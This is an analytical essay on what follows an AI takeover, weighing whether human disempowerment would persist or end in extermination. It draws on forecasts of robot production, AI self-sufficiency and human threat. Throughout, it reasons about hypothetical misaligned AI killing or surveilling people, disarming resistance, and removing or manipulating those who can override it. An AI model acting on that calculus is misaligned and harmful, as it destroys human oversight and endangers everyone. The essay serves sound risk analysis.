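# Human disempowerment after an AI takeover: a lasting condition or a prelude to extermination

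## The question and what a judgment of it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from the people who built them. A takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction, though discussions of the subject often treat the two as one. An AI might hold all effective power while billions of people are still alive but unable to resist it. Researchers who take the risk of takeover seriously disagree about whether that condition would last or end in the killing of those people.

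No AI system has ever taken power on that scale, so nobody can settle the question by observation. But it breaks down into smaller questions about labor, cost, danger and motive, and evidence bears on some of them.

### Terms

According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI with superhuman abilities, an AI is misaligned when it pursues aims its designers did not intend. Such an AI need not be malicious, and might simply be pursuing a high score on a badly chosen measure.

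A takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, against the intentions of their developers and without any human group controlling them. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposes roughly this definition in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also excludes cases where the AI gets its power by trading with people and largely keeps its side of the deals. A dictator who rules through obedient machines doesn't count either. Policy writers tend to use the broader phrase "loss of control". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher notes that extinction would not always follow, even if regaining control were impossible.

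Disempowerment means that people are alive but can no longer decide or block what happens to them. They might still run households, farms or towns, and may live in some comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could have meaningful control without supervising every machine, as long as they could change what the machines were for, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. A disempowered population has lost that ability. Disempowerment also comes in degrees. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical degrees would take extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such power is speculative. The question here assumes that a takeover has already disempowered people, so answering it does not show how likely the takeover was.

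Extinction means that no living people remain, whatever the cause. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, according to an article in Scientific American, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A population that can no longer have children is not extinct until its last member dies. Extermination is the deliberate killing of all or nearly all people, so it doesn't always cause extinction, and extinction can happen without it.

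### Why an AI without hatred might kill

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put the simplest case as an optimization problem. An AI runs the whole economy and wants as much as possible of some good $C^{\dagger}$ (paperclips, in the standard cartoon example). Its stock of machines $K$ grows according to

$$\dot K = Y - C^{\dagger} - \delta K,$$

where $Y$ is total output and $\delta$ is the rate at which machines wear out. Food and clean water for people appear nowhere in what the AI is maximizing, and every unit of output that goes to them is a unit it could have put into $C^{\dagger}$ or into more machines. The best amount to spend on people is therefore zero, and people die without anybody having wished them dead.

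This result depends heavily on the assumption that machines have replaced human labor, so people add next to nothing to $Y$. Before that point, feeding workers is an investment like any other.

An AI might also kill people for its own security. People who have built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could in principle build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this, especially if they were trying to evade surveillance.

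### Two views of what would follow

On what may be called the stage view, disempowerment is a stage on the way to extermination. People live only while the AI needs their work or finds it too risky to attack them. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once cars arrived and which survive now because some people enjoy having them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares treat survival under a misaligned AI as a niche outcome and expect the AI to consume the Earth for resources. They don't predict a long subjugation beforehand. On the stage view, that would happen only if the AI took power before it could do without people, or before it could safely attack them.

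On one view, a powerful AI would need only a weak reason to keep people alive, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually command. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to exploit them, unlike farm animals or conquered peoples. It compares humanity to a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which humans probably wouldn't let die out if saving it took almost no resources and was completely safe. If AIs had even that much regard for humanity, and could keep their own values from drifting, disempowerment could last indefinitely.

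A commenter on the essay objected that lasting disempowerment depends on a very fragile balance. The commenter argued that people would go extinct, quickly or slowly, if an AI valued them slightly less relative to other uses of the same resources, and would get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. The objection has some force, since an AI's regard for people would have to fall within a particular range. But if keeping people alive takes as few resources as Greenblatt thinks, that range includes even quite faint regard.

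Greenblatt accepts Soares's main point, that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them all. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, argued that sparing people would use so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh what the AI stood to gain by killing them. The two camps therefore disagree largely about whether the AI would have even a faint reason to spare people, and whether it would act on it. Soares thinks giving an AI such a reason is almost as hard as full alignment.

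The two views also differ on how an AI's growing strength affects people's safety. On the stage view, people are in the greatest danger once the AI no longer needs or fears anyone. On the cheap-survival view, they may become safe at that point, because an AI that cannot lose has little to gain by killing them.

### What "stable" means

Whether a condition is stable depends on the time span considered and the chance per year that it ends. If that yearly chance is a constant $m$, the condition has a probability $e^{-mt}$ of surviving $t$ years and lasts $1/m$ years on average. Growiec and Prettner use this formula for extinction risk and count the years from the takeover. At 1 percent a year, disempowerment has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a decade, a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 5 percent chance of lasting three centuries. Most people would call that stable over a decade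 but not over a century. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting three centuries is 74 percent.

Forecasters use very different time spans. Greenblatt counts a takeover as having caused extinction if everyone is dead within 300 years because of it, while many public forecasts cover one decade. Comparing two such forecasts requires converting them to the same period first.

Disempowerment could also end with people recovering control, perhaps with the help of a rival AI. If it had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, and half of that was the chance of people recovering control, only the other half could be extermination. Judging the risk of extermination therefore requires an estimate of the yearly chance that killing begins.

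That chance need not be constant, and this is where the simple formula can mislead. In one case that Growiec and Prettner model, an AI supplies something people need only because it can't yet separate that thing from what it values. People survive with certainty until the separating technology arrives, and then they die. Fifty quiet years under such an AI would be no evidence about the fifty-first. Four dates therefore need separate estimates:

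- the loss of human control, when the takeover is complete;
- the end of usefulness, when the AI would lose nothing in output or security if human labor disappeared;
- the end of threat, when people have practically no chance of damaging, displacing or defeating the AI, alone or by helping a rival;
- the start of killing, if there is any.

Only the loss of control has a fixed place in the sequence, because it defines the starting point, though some killing might come before it. Greenblatt thinks an AI might kill a great many people during the takeover to raise its chance of winning. The end of human usefulness is different from AI self-sufficiency, which Ajeya Cotra describes in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* as the ability of AI systems and their factories, mines and robots to keep growing in number with no human input. A self-sufficient AI could survive without human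 workers but still benefit somewhat from having them.

People who could do serious damage give the AI a motive to get rid of them but also a reason to hesitate, because it might lose everything if an attack failed. If people stop being useful while they are still a threat, only that risk deters the AI from attacking. If they stop being a threat first, the AI can keep them as a harmless workforce for as long as their work is worth having.

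### Three ways people could disappear

Deliberate killing is the most obvious way humanity could die out, and the one the word "extermination" covers. People could also die as a side effect of industrial expansion, the rapid growth of AI-run factories, mines and power plants. Greenblatt mentions enough waste heat to boil the oceans. Soares imagines an AI enclosing the sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the biosphere. Or the population could dwindle because too few children are born. Growiec and Prettner observe that even an AI concerned with average human welfare might prefer a small population, and could get one by anything from birth control to killing.

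Different conditions would prevent each of these. An AI with no reason to attack people will not deliberately kill them. But if it is expanding its industry, it will kill them as a side effect unless it makes some effort to protect them, such as slowing down or moving them into shelters. Dwindling depends on whether people have the means and the wish to raise children, and on whether the AI lets them.

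Dwindling is also slow, so its classification depends on the time span chosen. If births stopped, the last person would die in roughly 120 years, well within Greenblatt's limit. If each generation were instead half the size of the one before, with thirty years between them, 8 billion people would still have about 8 million descendants after 300 years.

### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need to answer this question because the chance of human extinction from an AI takeover depends on both the chance of a takeover and the chance that it leads to extinction. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. A figure of 10 percent could come from someone who gives takeover a 10 percent chance and expects it always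 to kill everyone, or from someone who gives takeover a 50 percent chance and expects extinction one time in five. The extinction estimate alone doesn't show that these two people disagree profoundly about how likely a takeover is and what would follow it.

The most drastic response that Gruetzemacher considers is shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Losing power could affect life-supporting equipment for billions of people. How much of that harm emergency planners should accept depends partly on whether the alternative is death or a long subjugation. If an AI offered people survival in return for surrender, they would have to make the same comparison with less time.

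Disempowerment would be unacceptable even if it never led to extermination. Greenblatt, whose rough guess is that a takeover leads to extinction about one time in four, thinks moderate disagreements about that chance shouldn't much change what people do now, since a takeover that spared everyone would still be a disaster. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is optimistic about survival, but says humanity would never have nearly all of some 4 billion reachable galaxies, or any chance for its members to become the equals of the AIs in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an AI lab employee who considered permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI much better than everyone dying. Teslo replies that life without any say over the future gives up a great deal of what makes human life worth preserving. The employee's ranking is hard to dispute, but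 it assumes that the AI's rule would be lasting and benevolent, and a misaligned AI's rule might be neither.

### The estimates, in order

1. How long the AI would need human labor. This gives the end of usefulness, and with it the period in which killing people would be plainly self-defeating.
2. How fast people stop being a threat, compared with how fast they stop being useful.
3. What it costs to keep people alive. The bill includes containment, meaning everything the AI does to keep living people from becoming a threat.
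4. What the AI gains by waiting. An AI that spares people this year can still kill them next year, whereas killing them forecloses every other choice. The value of keeping the choice open until more is known is called option value.
5. Which motives remain once people are neither useful nor dangerous. They might include slight regard for people, dealings with other powerful parties who want them alive, or active dislike.
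6. Whether anyone could rely on a promise of survival. Such a promise might benefit both sides and fail anyway, because the AI would later gain by breaking it and nothing could stop it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Past regimes that held large populations at their mercy offer a partial check on this reasoning, as do published takeover scenarios that give a date and a cause for the deaths they describe. The estimates then combine into a probability that the killing begins within a stated number of years.

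## Estimating how long an AI would need human labor

How long an AI's need for labor protects people depends on how quickly machines can replace human workers. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test of self-sufficiency, which asks whether the AIs could keep multiplying if every human suddenly died.

To pass the test, AIs would need robots and industry as well as intelligence. Robots would have to keep the power plants running and repair the buildings that house the AIs' chips. For a while the AIs could multiply by rewriting their code so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines. They would also need new data centers, more power plants and more robots. Cotra adds that over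 longer periods they would have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, shortages of raw materials, and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI might know how to do all these jobs and still fail the test because it controlled too few machines. If people were still maintaining power plants when they died, the AI might not manage to build robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that more than a couple of years would pass between AIs being able to do the jobs and actually doing them, since AI companies and their suppliers would profit from automating their own work. She thinks AIs might pass the test within five years, and are more likely than not to do so within ten.

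### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

An AI could count as self-sufficient even if its output would fall by 99 percent without people, and it would then have an excellent reason to keep them. In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra therefore sets out three thresholds based on how much output an industry would lose if its human workers disappeared.

Farming would still lose 100 percent of its output without people, because nobody would be there to operate the tractors and combine harvesters. Without those machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines can produce anything at all by themselves, *parity* when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when output would rise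 if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner who overrules the computer loses games and one who always defers to it contributes nothing.

A chip plant might make 100 wafers a day with people and AIs working together. At adequacy, it might make one a day without people. At parity, it might make 40 without people and 30 without AIs. At supremacy, it would make 101 without people, because working around them had slowed production.

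AIs become self-sufficient when they reach adequacy across everything that goes into producing and running AIs, but humans remain useful until AIs reach supremacy. As a rough guide to the time between the two in AI research, Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years (and wouldn't be very surprised if it had already arrived), parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The transition would probably take longer in physical production, because somebody has to build the machines.

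### The disagreement between Cotra and Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated these forecasts with Cotra in Asterisk in 2026. Her estimate was ten years, but he saw less than a 10 percent chance of AI self-sufficiency within twenty. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient at 10 or 20 percent.

Part of their disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Assuming a takeover settles much of this, because an AI able to take over the world could presumably work out how to control a robot arm. It doesn't settle the arguments about bodies, materials and numbers.

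Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports her view with evidence that amputees have farmed and welded with two rigid fingers on a cable, and that operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after somebody redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. That redesign would take time and labor, so bad hands would probably delay the replacement of human workers rather than prevent it permanently.

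Repair costs are a better objection. Lee describes a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also recalls visiting a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot but the robots still weren't everywhere, and he suspects that upkeep and thin profit margins were the reason. An AI that had seized power would not need its robots to make a profit, and might accept terrible margins to end its dependence on people. But it would still need people or other robots to replace broken elbow motors.

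Lee's next argument is about tacit knowledge, which workers have but manuals don't record. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Another reply is that the experts would still be there after a takeover, so the AI could watch them work for as long as it liked and coerce or pay them to explain what they were doing. Tacit knowledge gives an AI a strong reason to keep certain engineers alive for a few years, but little reason to keep the rest of the population alive.

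Some jobs are scattered across the world, such as climbing a telephone pole, crawling under a floor to connect a cable, or attending to one particular mine in Chile. Lee argues that even if robots did 99 percent of the work at each site, each site would still need a person within reach, and the total number of people would be large. This is persuasive for the current economy, but an AI could abandon much of that economy. Binder notes that an automated industrial sector can grow just as fast whether or not machines can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, found it hard to separate the industries that support AI from everything else. Chip making depends on thousands of components, and there may be little incentive to automate the production of each one. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots that can do whatever job comes up.

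Lee also expects specialized machines to stay cheaper than humanoids. For example, a robot bolted to the floor does most of a job while a person carries parts to it and fixes it when it breaks. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone released from the other nineteen tasks could move to the last one. This answers Lee's point about growth but partly supports his view that humans would remain useful. An AI expanding its industry might want nearly the whole human workforce until it automated the final task, though it could do without 95 percent of them if it were content with its current output.

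Finally, an AI might not need conventional robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find something similar eventually, but that it could take decades. Nobody has much evidence either way. If this route did work, it would not show up in robot sales, so a forecast based only on robot production would overstate how long an AI would need human labor.

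### Workers with earpieces

An AI might run the physical economy by directing people long before robots can do everything. Lee imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could match people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind the scenario *AI 2027*, described something similar to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He said a superintelligence could hire people who knew nothing about construction and coach them by phone, part by part.

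*The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, also discusses how productive such workers might be. One reader objected that the analysis relied too heavily on a normal distribution of worker quality, in which the best workers are only moderately better than the average. If the best are many times better, an AI that could coach ordinary workers up to that standard would gain far more. It is uncertain how much coaching can achieve, because an AI giving instructions through an earpiece could tell a novice which bolt to turn but might not be able to convey how tight it should feel.

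Under this arrangement, the AI still needs people's physical labor but no longer needs their skills. A chip engineer with thirty years' experience might be hard to replace today. Once the AI has learned what the engineer knows, an untrained person could do the same job by following its instructions through an earpiece. The AI would still need a human workforce, but it could replace almost any individual worker.

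### How many people it would need

A single date for self-sufficiency doesn't show how many workers AIs would need before then. Suppose AIs become self-sufficient in 2036 in two different worlds. In the first, they need 20 million workers until 2035, while in the second they need only 5,000 from 2030 onward. Nearly everyone in the second world stops being useful to the AIs, and so loses the protection that usefulness gave them, five years sooner.

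Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep the world's AIs running. She finds it plausible that an AI civilization of reasonable size could one day need only thousands of people, along with millions of robots. Lee disagrees. He first suggested that a society of workers with earpieces would take tens of millions of people, then said he didn't know whether the scattered jobs would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

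Even a larger guess, such as 20 million workers, is only a quarter of 1 percent of the world's 8 billion people. If each worker needed four other people to provide food, clothing, medical care and other support, the AI would have a practical reason to keep 100 million people alive, or a little over 1 percent of humanity. An AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could safely kill everyone, but it could kill nearly everyone years earlier if it could do so without wrecking the supply chains that it and its workers relied on.

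Cotra draws attention to the point at which an AI would need only thousands or hundreds of people. It might then find enough willing collaborators, or coerce the people it needed. Whether those few would have the leverage to protect anyone else is a separate question from how many of them there are.

### Robots in 2026

Humanoid robots are the easiest part of this to count. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and forecast over 50,000 for the year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reported that Counterpoint counted more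 than 38,000 in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter.

Other counts differ a good deal. For the first half of the year, TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives a worldwide figure of 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. This twofold difference equals about six months of growth at the recent pace.

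How buyers use the robots matters more. Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Zhang (2026) reports in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that one Chinese company raised its cumulative output from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks, but these were consumer robots. Denain and Rivière call the current growth of humanoids probably anomalous because most buyers don't yet want the machines for useful work.

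Prices are already low enough that a durable robot could quickly pay for itself. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of nearly 60,000 robots and revenue of about $1.6 billion for 2026, or roughly $27,000 a robot. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But it would have to last that long, and a robot that broke for good after one week would have earned back only about $5,000, a sixth of its price.

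The evidence on reliability is patchy. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* records a trial in March 2026 in which two humanoids fitted nuts on a car assembly line owned by their maker, Xiaomi. They kept up with the line's 76-second cycle and succeeded 90.2 percent of the time over three hours. Live in the Future calculates that this rate would mean about 38 faulty operations in an eight-hour shift, each needing a person to fix it, whereas trained workers succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Robots do better at easier jobs. IIoT World reports a success rate above 99.9 percent for AGIBOT's G2 robot, which loads tablet computers into test stations at a Chinese electronics factory. But a job made of 100 steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, goes right only about 90 percent of the time. None of these figures measures how long a robot runs before it breaks,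 which is the basis of Lee's objection.

Chip plants are harder to judge. Lee supposes machines already do most of the routine work there, and people stay mainly to fix them. If so, the remaining jobs are the least routine and the hardest to automate. Neither he nor Cotra offers a figure. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain, starting with how much physical work people still do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips, and at the power plants.

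### From robot output to a date

Suppose manufacturers make $P$ robots a year and output doubles every $d$ years. The time until they have made $N$ robots in total is

$$t = d \log_2\left(1 + \frac{N}{Pd}\right).$$

An $N$ of 20 million is in line with Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AIs. Building that many robots would take about 10 years if output starts at 20,000 a year and doubles yearly, or 5.5 years if it doubles every six months. Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 is a more current starting figure, at 50,000. If only robots that go to factories and warehouses count (18 percent of shipments in the first half of the year), the starting figure is 9,000.

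| Robots a year at the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 50,000 | 8.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 9,000 | 11.1 years | 6.1 years |

The starting figure makes little difference. Multiplying it by two and a half shortens the estimate by less than a year and a half, while halving the doubling time shortens it by nearly half. So the estimate depends mostly on how long the growth continues. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, forecasts shipments of over 510,000 in 2030. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, that means doubling about every 14 months, and at that pace reaching the 20 million would take about ten years.

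A shortage of parts could slow the production of humanoid robots. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of reducers would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if other industries got none. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Doubling production every six months from 50,000 a year would give 12.8 million a year by then, which is optimistic, while doubling it every year would give 800,000, which looks cautious. Their analysis leaves out superintelligent management and robots that build other robots, both of which would speed up production.

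The estimate counts every robot as a worker from the day it leaves the factory, so it could be badly wrong if robots break down quickly. If every robot broke beyond repair after a week, only about 1 percent would be working when the total in the 50,000 row reached 20 million. Keeping 20 million in service would require building a billion a year. If production doubled every year, reaching that rate would take about 15 years instead of 8.6. That rate is also nearly seventy times the 15 million a year that Denain and Rivière think would need unusually good luck by 2030.

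More realistically, people would repair the robots. Twenty million robots that each broke once a week would need 20 million repairs a week. If a technician could do one repair a day, five days a week, the work would take 4 million technicians. The AI would therefore still depend on 4 million people after replacing 20 million workers with robots. Robots might eventually do the repairs, but until they can, the number of robots is a poor measure of how close the AI is to managing without people.

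Durability matters less once robots last a couple of years, because if production doubles yearly, about three-quarters of all the robots ever made are less than two years old. A durable robot working around the clock could also work as many hours as about four people on a 40-hour week, which would lower the target to 5 million robots and save roughly two years at that growth rate.

### How fast an automated industry could grow

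The calculation so far bases the growth of robot output on recent sales. Binder instead asks how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one holds. These tables can be used to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they used their output to build more capacity.

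In a version with a single industry, machines worth $K$ produce new machines worth $sK$ a year, and a fraction $\delta$ of the stock wears out each year. The stock therefore grows at the rate $s - \delta$ and doubles in $\ln 2/(s-\delta)$ years. To double in one year, $s - \delta$ must be about 0.69.

Binder finds that, with 2017 production methods, the whole economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and because new factories are useless without workers. The result would hardly change even if robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumes.

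Getting to that point takes longer. If AI could do all human cognitive work tomorrow, Binder expects that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. In the meantime, factories might well employ more people than before. A takeover during that boom would come when human labor was most valuable, shortly before its value collapsed.

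*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, considers much faster growth. It describes industry moving from workers directed by AI, to machines that reproduce without human help, to manufacturing that places individual atoms, and it discusses the case for output that doubles every week. Kokotajlo defends similar speeds by pointing out that grass doubles in a few weeks and algae in hours, so physics doesn't forbid an industry that does the same. He treats this as an upper bound, but a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected to that kind of reasoning because evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. That may be right, but grass doesn't have to make computer chips, and its existence doesn't show how soon anyone could build an industry that grows as fast. Weekly doubling is possible in principle, but it is a poor basis for estimating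 the first few years after a takeover.

Neither Cotra nor Lee directly forecasts those first years, which are the ones that matter to the survivors. If an AI took power in 2030, it would need people for up to about six years by Cotra's forecast and for more than forty by Lee's median. But Lee's obstacles include regulators and poor profits, which would not hold back an AI that ruled the world, so after a takeover the early part of his range deserves more weight than he gives it. For a takeover around 2030, three to ten years seems a reasonable guess. The low end assumes that robot production surges as Denain and Rivière think plausible. The high end assumes that production only doubles every year or so and that the robots are durable. For most of that time, the AI would need fewer and fewer people. If the takeover came in 2040, machines might already be able to manage without people, in which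 case the need for human labor would not protect anyone.

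## Comparing how fast human usefulness and human threat decline

People might still be a threat to an AI that no longer needed their labor. Whether they stop being a threat before they stop being useful depends partly on what kind of threat they pose.

### How people could still hurt an AI

After a takeover, workers could refuse to work, or could sabotage the machines they looked after. Parts of the old armed forces might survive. People could also help a rival AI or build a new one.

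The threat of strikes declines most predictably, because a strike harms the AI only as much as the AI needs the strikers' work. Once robots can do a job, workers gain nothing by refusing to do it. The threat of sabotage would probably decline more slowly. Workers replaced by robots lose access to the plant, but people could still attack it from outside.

Whether armed resistance could succeed depends less on robots than on how thoroughly the AI disarms and watches people. In a podcast interview with Patel, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought through takeover scenarios, doubted that guerrillas could hold out against an AI as the Taliban and the Vietcong did against American forces. He says American troops could destroy any fixed position, but ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from suppressing local violence. An AI might have no such limits, and it would have enough mental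 labor to follow everyone through existing cameras and microphones. His argument assumes the AI already controls the territory. He thinks AIs would be most vulnerable at the start, when they still depended on large data centers that are easy to find.

People could remain dangerous to the AI in charge as long as it had a rival AI they could join. Shulman points out that most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec Empire were local people who sided with the Spanish. A rival AI could similarly recruit people, but it would need fewer of them as its own machines improved. War between AIs could also kill people who threatened nobody. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called such a war the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI trying to win might grab resources from people or expand its industry recklessly.

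The ability to build a new AI may last longest, because people would still know how it was done. They would also need chips and power. Lee guesses that restarting chip making without the industry's specialists could take decades, which suggests that a population without chip plants would be slow to produce a rival. But an AI could not easily be sure it had found every existing chip, and people could pass their knowledge on to the next generation.

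### Whether killing is easier than policing

Soares argues that killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them all to keep them from building another superintelligence. The AI could instead make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand any that they built, but he thinks killing them would probably be easier than that too. He sees no reason for the AI to leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

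One commenter replied that even several AI guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. Another problem for Soares's argument is that some people could survive an attempt to kill everyone, and they would have strong reason to fight. Still, a few thousand people in hiding could hardly run a chip industry, so even an incomplete extermination would make a new superintelligence much less likely.

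How much an AI gains from killing people depends on its strength. Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by it. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. He doesn't derive these figures, so they are best read as a claim that the danger would be tiny.

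In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill more people. An AI that held most but not all power might be more likely to keep it if most people were dead. Sparing people might also help, by keeping human allies for a while. Excluding cases where industrial expansion causes extinction, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If he is right, AIs that kill for security would usually stop well short of extermination.

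This creates a difficulty for Soares, who doesn't expect long fights over resources and suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. An AI with a decisive advantage would have the least to fear from people. His best answer is that people could build a new superintelligence far more dangerous than themselves. But it would threaten the first AI only if it could catch up, starting with a few hidden chips against an opponent that owned the world's industry. His separate argument, that an indifferent AI would use up the resources people need, doesn't depend on the AI fearing anyone.

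An AI that wants to reduce the threat from humans may not need to kill them. Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human power to override an AI as a constant disadvantage to any AI that regards its goal as settled. The AI might respond by removing the people who hold this power, complying with them, making itself indispensable or influencing them so that they never use it. Its choice depends on the drawbacks of each option. Clark also observes that the people able to override an AI may be a small part of the population, which makes it easier to deal with them alone.

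Clark writes mainly about AIs that people can still correct, but the point about small numbers also applies after a takeover. Few people know how to design advanced chips or train advanced AI. An AI trying to prevent people from building a rival could confine or kill those few and leave everyone else alone. They might also be among the last people whose knowledge the AI needed.

### Being needed as a source of power

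Usefulness and threat are linked because workers the AI needs can hurt it by stopping work. If 20 million unreliable robots needed 4 million human technicians, those technicians could halt much of the AI's industry. They could also sabotage the robots while repairing them. An AI would have a strong motive to first automate the jobs that gave people the most leverage, even if other jobs were easier to automate.

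*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human participation to function. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken, even without a sudden takeover.

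*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, agrees that cultures have always had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that a state would have less reason to look after citizens whose work was worthless. But unless the AI is misaligned, the critique expects a small group of people to hold power rather than all humans to lose it. People would still own the capital, could tax whatever the AIs earned and could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. The critique estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

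A takeover by misaligned AI would remove those protections, because no human would control the capital, the tax office or the advisers. The critique is a good reason to doubt that people would drift into total disempowerment under well-aligned AI, but it does little to weaken the claim that people are safer while whoever holds power needs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include only feedback loops that make things worse, although people who notice a danger often organize against it. If people reacted the same way after a takeover, the threat from them might rise before it fell. Workers who saw robots arriving might revolt while they could still do damage. Jedlička is writing about societies where people can organize, which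 would be much harder under an AI that read every message. But an AI that expected a revolt might attack people before they could start one.

Research on human rulers gives some support to the idea that being needed protects people. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, examines how leaders deal with the threat of revolution. A leader can placate potential rebels with better public services, or restrict the free press, public meetings and communications that help them organize. These restrictions also make people less productive, which reduces revenue for a leader who depends on taxing their work. A leader with income from oil or foreign aid loses little by imposing them.

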